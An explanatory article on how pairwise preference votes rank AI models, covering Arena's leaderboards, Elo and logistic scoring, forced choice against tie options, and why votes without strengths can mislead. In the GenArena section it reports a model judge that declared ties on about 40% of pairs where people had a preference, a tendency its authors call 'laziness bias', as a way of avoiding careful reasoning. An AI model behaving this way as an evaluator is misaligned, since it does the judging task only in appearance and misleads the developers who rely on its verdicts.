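# Pairwise preference judgments of AI outputs: forced choices, ties, win rates and Elo leaderboards

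## How two AI outputs are compared

In a pairwise preference judgment, a judge compares two AI outputs for the same prompt and says which is better, or that neither is. The judge can be a member of the public, a paid rater or another AI model, and the outputs can be chat replies, code, pictures or video. One judgment, or vote, is very little evidence of which model is better, but thousands of them give a win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons that it wins. A further calculation on the same votes gives each model a rating, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Public leaderboards sort models by these ratings, and developers quote the ratings when they launch a product. The best-known leaderboards belong to Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot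 Arena and was later renamed LMArena.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose someone wants a short email that turns down a wedding invitation without giving offence. She selects battle mode on Arena and types her request. Users write all the prompts themselves. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform to researchers, explains that this freedom keeps people interested and brings in the variety of real use. Arena then picks two models at random. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every publicly available model usually has the same chance of being picked, though Arena may pick new and leading models more often. Both models receive her prompt, and the two emails appear side by side in random order, A on the left and B on the right, without the models' names.

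The user reads both outputs. If she can't decide, she can write a follow-up, which the same two models answer. Once she votes, the models' names appear, and according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), her next prompt goes to a new pair. The resulting line of data contains the prompt, the two outputs, which model was on which side, and the vote.

Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing votes, and Arena's *FAQ* excludes any vote cast after the names appear. A reply can still reveal its source by mentioning the company behind it, so *Chatbot Arena* used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

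Random order offsets some readers' habit of favouring one side of the screen. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a lean towards the left-hand answer in comparisons that Arena had inserted into ordinary chats. If one model always appeared on the left, that lean would raise its win rate. With random placement, each model gains from the lean about as often as it loses.

Voters also have more to read than they used to. *Chatbot Arena* reports that replies on the platform averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) up to January 2024. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) found an average of 800 in a pooled sample of 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025, or about 1,600 tokens for a voter who read both replies in full.

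### Why judges compare instead of giving marks

Two judges can agree on which output is better and still give different marks out of ten, because they have no shared sense of what each mark means. Suppose both prefer email A to email B, but the strict judge would give A a 5 and B a 4, while the lenient judge would give A an 8 and B a 7. If the strict judge marks only A and the lenient judge marks only B, B wins by 7 to 5 even though both judges prefer A. A single judge can also become stricter or more lenient over a long afternoon. Asking which output is better requires no shared scale, and both judges in the example would choose A. *Chatbot Arena* gives essentially this reason for its design, noting that it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many users.

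AI judges have this difficulty too. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, mark every response in their sample for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, then had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, mark a subset again. After the researchers grouped the marks into three bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10), the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of responses. That is decent agreement, but the bands are too coarse to separate two good answers. The marks also bunched at the top, with 40% of responses receiving a 10. A judge who sees two of those responses together may still clearly prefer one.

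A vote that records only which output won doesn't show how much better it was. A win over a very poor output also counts the same as a win over an excellent one, unless the scoring method accounts for the opponent's quality.

### Who votes, and what the votes decide

On public voting sites, the voters are whoever chooses to take part, and their votes produce a ranking that outsiders use to choose a model and developers use to advertise one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), for example, presented a new image generator with its rank in the headline. Sites differ in how they group the votes. Design Arena draws four models for each prompt and ranks all four through a knockout tournament of five pairwise votes.

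A developer's own rater study has a narrower purpose, such as deciding whether a new version of a model improves on the old one. The developer picks the prompts and raters, and can ask for more detailed judgments. In a comparison tool from NVIDIA, raters see two outputs with the models' identities hidden and choose among five answers, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B". They can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. NVIDIA recommends the tool for tasks with no correct answer to check against. Where a correct answer and a suitable metric exist, automatic scoring is enough.

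Model judges are language models that cast the votes in place of people. They are cheap enough to run on questions that would never attract enough human votes. *Chatbot Arena* used one to test which kinds of prompt separate a strong model from a weaker one, comparing answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat to 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Developers also use automatic judges during training. Arena noted in 2024 that most language models learn from a model judge or a reward model (a model that predicts which output people would prefer), in training runs that can cost millions of dollars.

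### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Turning votes into ratings involves probabilities, odds and log-odds, which are three ways to express how often one model beats another. If model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with model B, its probability of winning is p = 0.75. Its odds are the number of wins per loss, p / (1 − p), which here is 75/25, or 3 to 1. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 3, or about 1.10.

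| Probability that A wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

An even match has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two models only flips the sign.

Log-odds are useful because, unlike probabilities, they can be added across comparisons. This assumes that each model has a hidden score and that the log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the scores differ by 1.10 and 0.69, so A's score is 1.79 above C's. That predicts odds of 6 to 1, or a win rate of about 86%, for A against C, even if the two have never been compared. If we added percentages instead, A's 75% against B is 25 points above even and B's 67% against C is 17 above, which would give A 92% against C, and another 25-point step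 would give a win rate above 100%.

The logistic curve converts a score difference d back into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With d = 1.79 the formula gives 0.86, as before. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raising d from 0 to 1 lifts the win rate from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3 to 4 lifts the win rate only from 95% to 98%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

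Leaderboards usually convert these numbers to the Elo scale, where a difference of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds. Microsoft AI rated its new image generator 79 points above the previous one, which means odds of 1.58 to 1, or a predicted win rate of 61%, ignoring ties.

Hidden scores help most when there are many models. A leaderboard with 427 models, the size of Arena's text leaderboard, has 90,951 possible pairs, and many of those pairs are never compared because one model was retired before the other existed. Hidden scores replace the 90,951 win rates with 427 numbers. This requires the strong assumption that a single number per model is enough. When Fradkin and colleagues measured judged accuracy, differences between the models' averages made up only 9% of the variation, and the rest was among responses from the same model. Their own analysis applies the same logistic formula to individual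 responses and lets the score depend on the user as well.

### Where the method comes from

The method dates from 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment", a way to measure things that have no physical scale, such as attitudes or the perceived seriousness of crimes. He assumed that the impression each item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The more often one item beats another, the further apart they must be on the scale. Thurstone used the normal distribution. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a version with the logistic curve, which gives nearly identical probabilities and is easier to work with. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same model in the 1920s to rank chess players in incomplete tournaments. The most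 famous ratings of this type, Arpad Elo's, also come from chess, and his rule adjusts both players' ratings after each game.

Developers used comparisons to train chat models before comparisons were used to rank those models in public. Raters picked one of two replies, and developers trained the model to produce replies like the ones picked. These collections were large but came from few people. *Chatbot Arena* lists one by the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from 143 participants. By January 2024, the Chatbot Arena platform had itself collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users.

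### Arena in late 2026

Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research collective named LMSYS. It collected its first votes in April 2023 and launched publicly in May. In *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS announced that the project was moving to its own website, lmarena.ai. Its founders later turned it into a company. In January 2026 Arena dropped "LM", for "language model", from its name because the site no longer covered only language models.

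Arena has separate leaderboards for text chat, web search, questions about pictures and documents, web development, image generation and editing, and video. Its agent leaderboards, which rank models that carry out tasks with tools, use signals beyond preference votes, such as file downloads and repeated attempts.

Arena (2026) based its text leaderboard on 9,241,799 votes as of 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. With a 7-point lead, Carbon is predicted to beat Argon about 51% of the time, excluding ties. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place, was only 34 points behind Carbon, which is predicted to beat it 55% of the time. Arena prints a confidence interval and a rank spread next to each score. The confidence interval is the range of ratings compatible with the votes, and the rank spread gives the best and worst ranks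 the model could hold given those intervals.

Arena's vote counts cover different sets of votes, so they should be compared with care. Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes across the whole platform in June 2026, about nine times the number the text leaderboard used five months later. The art category of the text-to-image leaderboard alone had 953,510 votes on 29 November (Arena, 2026). Votes from the side-by-side mode, where users choose two models by name, are kept for research only and don't count toward any leaderboard.

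In battle mode the voter has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Voters are unpaid and can skip the vote when unsure, according to LMArena, as it was then called. In the comparisons that Fradkin and colleagues pooled, voters chose A 34% of the time and B 35%. They picked no winner in nearly a third of cases, declaring a tie in 17% and rejecting both outputs in 15% (the figures add up to more than 100% because of rounding).

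One newer source of Arena votes has no ties. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. Users can skip a comparison, but Arena discards the skips and keeps only votes for A or B.

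## Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

When neither output in a pairwise comparison looks better, a forced-choice design still requires the judge to pick a winner. Other designs allow a third answer, which different studies label "tie", "no preference" or "not sure". The choice of design affects a lot of data, since voters named no winner in nearly a third of the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues pooled.

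Psychologists and food companies argued about whether to allow ties long before chatbots existed. *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) traces the "undecided" answer back to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century pioneer in measuring perception. Fechner let participants say they were undecided and counted each such answer as half a vote for each side. About a hundred years later, psychologists dropped this option because of signal detection theory, a new mathematical account of perception. Product testers never settled the question, and ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), a current industrial standard for testing which of two products people prefer, covers both forced choices and tests that allow ties.

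### What a judge knows about a close pair

The argument for forcing a choice starts from a simple model of judgment. After reading two outputs, the judge has an impression, d, of how much better A is than B, which is positive when A seems better and negative when B does. Under forced choice, she votes for A if d is above zero and for B if it is below. When ties are allowed, she calls a tie if d is close to zero, say between −c and c, and otherwise names a winner. If this model is right, a tie usually hides a faint preference that she would have revealed if forced to choose.

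The same picture explains why some judges call more ties than others. Suppose a judge's impressions across many prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1, so that she leans slightly towards A. With a tie button and a narrow band (c = 0.2), she calls a tie on 15% of prompts, and A wins 61% of her decisive votes. A colleague with the same impressions but a wide band (c = 1) calls a tie on 67% of prompts, and A wins 68% of his decisive votes. Anyone who looked only at decisive votes would think the colleague liked A more. Under forced choice, both judges pick A 60% of the time, because c doesn't affect forced choices.

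Judges can differ greatly in how often they call a tie. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had eight language models compare copies of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, with A, B or tie as the possible answers. When asked which version they preferred overall, none of the eight called a tie more than about 4% of the time. When asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer, GPT-5.4 called a tie on 3% of the pairs with unlabelled advertisements and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91%. The text around the advertisement was the same in both versions, so a tie was a reasonable answer, and GPT-5.4's 3% is more surprising than Gemini's 91%.

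Forced choice also simplifies the arithmetic, because a single proportion describes the votes. The logistic formula that turns score differences into win rates covers only two outcomes, so Ai and colleagues, who kept ties, had to add a parameter for how readily judges declare a tie.

Some evidence suggests that direct comparison can reveal faint preferences. *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) reports that observers who had to pick the better of two images chose the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time, a preference that was harder to detect with a rating scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and the two answers received the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 pairs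 where the scores had tied but reference labels favoured one answer, and 78.5% of those choices agreed with the labels. However, both studies compare side-by-side choices with separate ratings, and GPT-5 had a tie option throughout. The results make it plausible that a tie can hide a preference, but neither study measures the effect of removing a tie option.

The opposing view is that a judge who can't tell two outputs apart has no preference to reveal, and will guess if forced to choose. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* identifies a contradiction in how perception researchers have modeled this. Their standard model of forced choice assumes that observers can always tell which of two stimuli is stronger, but their standard model of same-or-different tasks assumes a band within which observers can't tell. If that band exists, the same observers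 must be guessing within it when a forced-choice experiment doesn't let them answer "same".

### What guessing costs

A guess counts as a vote but is as likely to go to the worse output as to the better one, so a large number of guesses pulls the result towards 50:50. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) makes this point about blind product tests, and *Taste Tests* describes guessing as the main threat to the reliability of tests in the food industry.

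Forcing a choice also hides how many people have little or no preference. Suppose 30% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and the other half see little difference. If that half flip coins, the forced result is 55% for A and 45% for B, and a reader would conclude that 45% of people prefer B when only 20% do. The result would be the same if everyone had a firm opinion and 55% preferred A. A company choosing between the two products would want to distinguish these cases, because at least half of its customers would accept either product in the first, while nearly half would be unhappy with A in the second.

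In the best-known verdict on the question, the statistician Norman Gridgeman concluded from theory and taste tests that allowing ties rarely helps, except when the aim is to measure a population's preferences, where this second drawback matters (*Pair Comparison, with and without Ties*, 1959). He returned to the question in a survey of the field, *Statistics and Taste Testing* (1960). His distinction is also useful for AI models. A good deal of guessing is tolerable when the aim is only to find out which of two models is better, but not when reporting what share of users prefer each model, because forced choices count users with no preference as preferring one of them.

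One remedy keeps forced choice but asks each person more than once. *Measuring Simple Preferences* analyses a format in which each person makes four blind comparisons of the same two products. Someone who is guessing has only a 1 in 8 chance of picking the same product all four times, while someone with a steady preference does so nearly every time, so researchers can use the answers to estimate how many people are guessing. According to the study, an estimate within 5 percentage points requires a minimum of about 400 people, and the number rises rapidly as fewer people can tell the products apart. The method works better for products such as crisps than for chatbot replies, because a reader who sees the same two replies again will remember which one she chose.

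### A thousand votes under each format

Whether forcing a choice helps identify the better model depends on how undecided judges vote when they must choose. For example, of 1,000 judges, 300 might clearly favour A, 200 clearly favour B and 500 see little difference. A's lead is the share of votes for A minus the share for B. The larger this lead is relative to its standard error, the typical size of its random fluctuation, the stronger the evidence that A is better.

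To find the standard error, score each vote +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. The average score is the lead, p_A − p_B. The average of the squared scores is p_A + p_B, because every decisive vote has a square of 1. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of votes (less one, a small correction for estimating from a sample) gives the formula that the market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham recommend for preference tests with a "no preference" answer:

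variance of the lead = [p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²] / (n − 1)

With ties allowed, p_A is 0.3 and p_B is 0.2. The variance is (0.5 − 0.01)/999, or 0.00049, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0221. The lead of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 standard errors.

If the 500 must choose and flip coins, on average 250 go each way, which makes 550 votes for A and 450 for B. The lead is still 0.1, but the variance is now (1 − 0.01)/999, so the standard error rises to 0.0315 and the lead falls to 3.2 standard errors. About 4% of the time, the coin flips would favour B by enough to bring A's lead below 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

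If the 500 split 60:40 in favour of A when forced to choose, A gets 600 votes and B gets 400. The lead doubles to 0.2, with a variance of (1 − 0.04)/999 and a standard error of 0.0310, so it is 6.5 standard errors above zero.

| What the 500 undecided judges do | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties | Lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tie | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.0221 | 4.5 |
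| Flip coins | 550 | 450 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0315 | 3.2 |
| Lean 60:40 to A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0310 | 6.5 |

The two formats are equally good when the undecided judges, if forced to choose, split about 54:46 in favor of A. If L is A's lead under forced choice, its square divided by its variance is 999 × L²/(1 − L²). The corresponding figure with ties allowed is 999 × 0.01/0.49. These are equal when L² is 0.02, so L is about 0.141. A would then get 571 votes to B's 429, which requires the undecided judges to split 271 to 229. If they lean more strongly toward A, forcing a choice is better.

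The 54% figure is specific to this example, but the calculation generalises. If a share s of judges vote decisively when ties are allowed, forcing a choice gives a clearer result once the undecided judges lean at least √s/(1 + √s) times as far from an even split as the decided ones. In the example, s is 0.5 and the factor is 0.41. The decided judges are 10 points from even, so the undecided ones need to be about 4 points from even. The factor is always below a half, so forcing gives a clearer result whenever undecided judges lean in the same direction as decided ones and at least half as strongly. This assumes that the decided judges vote the same way under both formats, and that the only reason to want more votes is to find the winner.

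### How undecided people vote when pressed

Jenadeleh and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that gave the same people both formats. The background was a disagreement in image testing. A 2015 JPEG standard prescribed forced choice for checking whether compression leaves visible traces, but the first study to apply it added an undecided answer to reduce stress and fatigue, without offering evidence that it would. Jenadeleh's team used pictures of dots so that each question had a correct answer. Participants saw a picture with 300 dots beside one with 302 to 340, for up to five seconds, and said which had more. Each person judged 40 pairs by answering "left" or "right" and 40 with "not sure" as a third option. The team recruited 254 people online and excluded 19 who failed easy control questions or skipped too many, which left 235.

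The researchers favoured the "not sure" answer. Splitting those answers evenly between right and wrong gave curves that fitted the data better and were closer to the true numbers of dots. Participants also reported slightly less mental demand, with a median of 75 out of 100 against 77.5 under forced choice, but the median overall workload score was the same.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often undecided participants are right when forced to choose. Participants answered 9,332 questions in each format. They chose "not sure" 931 times when it was available. Without that option, they gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones. If their other answers were unaffected, the forced answers were right about 65% of the time, so many of these participants knew more than they thought. When "not sure" was available, 72.5% of the answers that picked a side were right. At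 that accuracy, the rule above favors forcing a choice if the undecided are right more than 61% of the time. The 65% estimate is higher than that, but chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from 52% to 77%, even if all answers are treated as independent. The two formats therefore work about equally well for finding out which picture has more dots.

The results for the hardest pairs, 302 dots against 300, are more surprising. Participants said "not sure" in only 64 of 464 cases. When they named a side, they were right 210 times and wrong 190 times, hardly better than chance, so most of the guessing continued even though they had a "not sure" button.

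Food researchers have found the same thing by giving people two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 consumers this way. When American consumers compared identical potato chips and could answer "no preference", only about 30% did. The option's position in the list made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised the share to as much as 60%. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, repeated the test with chips, orange juice and cookies. Again, most people reported a preference between identical samples, because people in a test assume that there is a difference to find.

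This weakens the case for a tie button. The thousand-vote example assumed that all 500 judges who see no difference would press it. If only 30% of them do and the rest choose at random, the result is 150 ties, 475 votes for A and 375 for B. A's lead is then 3.4 standard errors, only slightly more than the 3.2 under forced choice and well below the 4.5 if all 500 had pressed the button.

It also means that a low tie rate doesn't prove that judges see a difference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, examine correcting for this by measuring how people answer when the samples are identical and using those results as the baseline. They warn that an earlier test of this kind gave too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample, and they identify two tests that work well at ordinary sample sizes. The baseline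 varies with the type of product, so the 30% for potato chips can't be used for chatbot replies.

For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent is a pair of replies from the same model to the same prompt. The replies will usually differ, and one may be better, but neither side should win more often over many prompts. The tie rate on these pairs shows how often judges report no preference when both replies come from the same model. Arena removes the rare battles between a model and itself, so anyone who wants this baseline has to run their own study that includes such pairs.

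### A model judge with and without a tie button

Model judges can show the opposite fault. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for image generation and editing in which a model judge casts all the votes. It compares a judge that could declare a tie with one that had to choose, using pairs of AI outputs that people had already judged, some of them as ties. Each row below shows how the judge that could declare a tie voted on one type of pair.

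| Human verdict | Judge says A | Judge says B | Judge says tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| B is better | 6.8% | 54.0% | 39.2% |
| Tie | 17.8% | 16.8% | 65.4% |

On pairs where people preferred one output, the judge declared a tie nearly 40% of the time. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when ties weren't allowed. Li and colleagues call this "laziness bias" and suggest that the judge uses ties to avoid complex reasoning.

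The figures also show that the judge could often pick the output people preferred in pairs it had called ties. With the tie option, when it named a winner, it agreed with people about 89% of the time on pairs where they had one. Removing the option raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points, out of the roughly 39 points that had gone to ties. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on about 75% of the pairs it had previously called ties. Guessing would have got about 50% of them right, so forcing a choice is clearly better for this judge.

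But the 83.9% excludes pairs that people called ties. On those pairs, the judge that could call a tie agreed with people 65.4% of the time, while a judge that must name a winner can never agree. Across all pairs, the two formats would be equally accurate if about 31% of human verdicts were ties, and allowing ties would be more accurate if the share were higher. On Arena, the share of votes without a winner is about that high, though it includes votes that both outputs are bad.

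Removing the tie option may help human voters less than it helped the GenArena judge. The judge declared too many ties, whereas people who tasted identical chips declared too few, so there may be fewer hidden preferences to recover. The judge's accuracy was also measured by its agreement with human verdicts, but a person's own preference can't be checked against an outside answer, and a forced vote might record a faint preference or an invented one. Volunteers who have to choose between two long, nearly equal replies can also click at random or leave, whereas a model will keep examining pairs.

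The result may not carry over to other model judges either. The 40% came from one setup, probably with Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, the small open model that Li and colleagues used by default. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 used the tie option on only 3.9% of pairs. In the advertising study, GPT-5.4 called a tie on only about 3% of the comparisons that people had called ties. Removing the tie option would change little for judges like these, because they rarely use it.

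### The formats in use

Arena's ordinary battles let voters choose "tie" or "both bad" instead of a winner. "Both bad" lets a voter reject two wrong answers, even if she finds one less bad than the other. A forced vote would record that preference but not the rejection. The two buttons also give voters more ways to express indifference, and in the potato-chip tests, having more ways to do so was enough to increase the number of people who did.

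Some studies allow ties but discourage them. Raters for Aya, a multilingual model that Cohere's research lab released in 2024, were told to use ties sparingly. Judges who follow such an instruction narrow the band around zero in which they call a tie. This probably recovers some faint preferences, but each rater decides what "sparingly" means, so judges can still differ in how readily they call ties, which they can't under forced choice.

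In the advertising study, people could answer A, B or tie to each of the six questions about a pair. Ai and colleagues kept the ties because indifference is a meaningful answer when two versions differ only in where an advertisement sits. People could answer tie even when asked which advertisement they would click if forced to click one.

GenArena settled on forced choice. Its judge must name the better image, and it also gives a grade from 1 to 6 and states its confidence. The two middle grades allow for uncertainty, but one favors image A and the other image B, so the scale has no neutral point. GenArena still produces ties because it has each pair judged twice, with the images swapped the second time, and records a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

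Arena inserts comparisons into ordinary chats and lets users skip them. It discards the skips, so the remaining votes look like forced choices. Some users may skip because they see no difference between the answers, and discarding those skips amounts to deleting ties. Others may skip because they came for an answer and have no interest in comparing two. Discarding their skips does no harm if they would have voted like everyone else.

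Deleting ties can make models look further apart. In the thousand-vote example, if all 500 undecided judges skipped, A would win 60% of the remaining votes, a gap of 70 Elo points. If they flipped coins instead, A would win 55%, a gap of 35 points. Arena doesn't publish how many users skip, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is. The inserted comparisons also involve longer, harder prompts and more coding than ordinary battles, so a difference between the two sets of votes could have other causes.

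These are also the votes in which Arena found a lean towards the left-hand answer. Arena doesn't say what caused it, but users who click the first reply they see to get back to their conversation would produce such a lean. People who guess don't necessarily choose each side equally often. Placing the answers at random keeps this habit from favouring either model on average, but the guesses still add noise.

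### Which format to choose

Forced choice is the better format when the only question is which of two models is ahead and the judges are likely to have faint preferences that point the same way as the clear ones. This applies to paid raters with time to read closely and to model judges that call too many ties, as GenArena's did. Forced choice is also useful when judges differ widely in how readily they call ties and each judge sees a different set of models. Otherwise, a model that is shown more often to judges who call ties readily would collect more ties than its rivals.

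A tie button is better when the aim is to measure indifference. A developer replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one wants to know how many users can't tell them apart, and that can't be worked out from a forced-choice result of 52 to 48. A tie button also makes sense when many pairs really are equal, such as two correct answers to an arithmetic problem, and when the judges are volunteers who can leave. Because people press the button less often than they should, it works best with a baseline of how often they press it when both outputs come from the same model.

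When the judge is a model, it is safer to test both forced choice and allowing ties on a small set of pairs that people have already judged than to rely on a general rule. The set should include pairs that people called ties, because leaving them out makes forced choice look better than it is.

Human judges who call a tie can then be asked which output they would pick if they had to. This keeps the tie on record and shows whether undecided judges lean toward one output. About 600 follow-up answers are enough to measure that lean to within 4 percentage points, which is just enough to distinguish an even split from the 54% at which forcing a choice starts to help in the thousand-vote example.

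## What a vote without a strength leaves out

A decisive vote records only which of two outputs the voter preferred. It doesn't record how much better the winner was, whether either output was any good, or whether the winner contained a mistake the voter couldn't spot, so a model can win most of its votes and still be a bad choice.

### Nine small wins and one dangerous loss

Suppose a clinic compares two models on ten typical questions from patients. On nine of them, model A's answer is slightly clearer than model B's. On the tenth, a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and A wrongly answers yes. A judge who knows the right answer votes for A nine times and for B once. A's 90% win rate is equivalent to a lead of 382 Elo points, about eleven times the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

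To decide which model is better, the clinic has to weigh the dangerous answer against the nine slightly clearer ones. If each slightly clearer answer earns A 1 point and the dangerous one loses it 100, A's total is 9 − 100 = −91, and B is much better. B is better whenever the dangerous answer loses A more than 9 points, but the votes don't record how bad that answer was. They would be the same if A's tenth answer had only been a little clumsy, and then A would be the better model.

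The clinic can't answer its question by collecting more votes. If it ran 10,000 prompts with the same mix, A would still win about 90% of them, and only the confidence interval would narrow.

### Why no method can get around this

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no method that uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength, can always select the most preferred model. They were writing about training, where a developer uses comparisons to choose among the models it could produce, but the proof applies equally to choosing between two finished models.

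The theorem assumes a single preference to satisfy, the developer's, so it doesn't depend on voters disagreeing with each other. That preference must meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some random mix of A and C is exactly as good to her as B, which rules out infinitely bad answers.
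- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third model, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers.

Together these conditions mean that a model's value is a sum over prompts, and some prompts can matter far more than others. The method may use any number of comparisons, but it has to succeed for every preference of this kind and every set of available models.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer about medicines, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. A clinic and a greeting-card company would vote the same way on each prompt, but the clinic prefers model 1 overall and the card company prefers model 2. Any method that uses only those votes must recommend the same model to both, so it recommends the wrong model to one of them.

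This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often directions mislead in practice. For one estimate of that, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as wholes. A training method that used only directions favoured the model the person preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and one that also used strengths did so in 90%. Directions were usually enough here, though they would presumably do worse where a few prompts account for most of the risk.

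Win rates don't reliably show strength of preference, because an answer preferred by 99% of people isn't necessarily much better than one preferred by 60%. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, though the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one vote on any given pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a win rate for that pair.

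### Asking judges to name a price

To collect preference strengths directly, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics. Their raters picked the better of two answers and then entered the most they would pay, hypothetically, to get it instead of the other answer. The researchers chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which isn't true of a 5 and a 1 on a rating scale. They divided each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices to keep raters who named large sums from dominating.

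Five raters priced more than 25,000 comparisons this way. In one high-priced pair (6.34 after rescaling), the losing answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair priced at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the winner was more formal and informative. The raters said naming a price took 6–10% longer than picking a winner.

The researchers then trained the same small model once on directions and once on prices. On new pairs, the two versions favoured the better answer about equally often (51.1% and 51.6%). When the researchers gave higher-priced pairs more weight, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. Where the difference was mainly one of style, the direction-only version did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on prices seems to have shifted the model's accuracy towards differences that raters cared about, without making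 it right more often overall.

The prices are rough, however. When several raters judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time. The theorem is about the developer's preference, but the prices came from students and freelancers. A freelancer who recognises a dangerous answer about medicines may still have little idea what it would cost a clinic.

### When strengths add only noise

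Strengths can also make a ranking worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) studied comparisons in which every vote has a direction and a whole-number strength, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 2 for "much better". They ranked items by adding up each item's votes, counting wins as positive and losses as negative. They proved that replacing every strength with 1 produces fewer ranking errors, under their assumptions and with enough comparisons.

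Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer A and 40 prefer B, and half of each group say "much better". If those votes count as 2 and the rest as 1, A's average lead is 0.30, or 1.9 standard errors. If every vote counts as 1, the average lead is only 0.20, but that is 2.0 standard errors because the scores vary less. The graded version would need about 12% more votes to give an equally clear result. On a five-point strength scale where one vote in six in each group is a 5 and the rest are 1s, it would need 83% more.

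The answer changes if the strength of a preference depends on which model won. In the table, the 60:40 split and the total of 50 "much better" votes stay the same, and only who casts the "much better" votes changes.

| Who says "much better" | Average lead for A, directions only | Average lead for A, with strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of A's 60 voters, 20 of B's 40 | 0.20 (2.0 standard errors) | 0.30 (1.9 standard errors) |
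| 40 of A's 60 voters, 10 of B's 40 | 0.20 (2.0) | 0.50 (3.3) |
| 10 of A's 60 voters, all 40 of B's | 0.20 (2.0) | −0.10 (−0.6) |

*When Less Is More* assumes the situation in the top row. In its model, the true gap between two items affects which one wins but not how strongly the voter prefers it, so the strengths carry no information about the ranking and can only add noise. The model also defines the better item as the one more likely to win a vote, so the clinic's problem can't arise in it. The assumption that the gap doesn't affect strength looks doubtful even for basketball, one of the paper's own examples, because a much stronger team should win by more points.

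The proof also covers only rankings made by adding up votes, and it excludes ties. In simulations with two items, directions alone did better only above a certain number of comparisons, and that number was lower when the gap between the items was wider.

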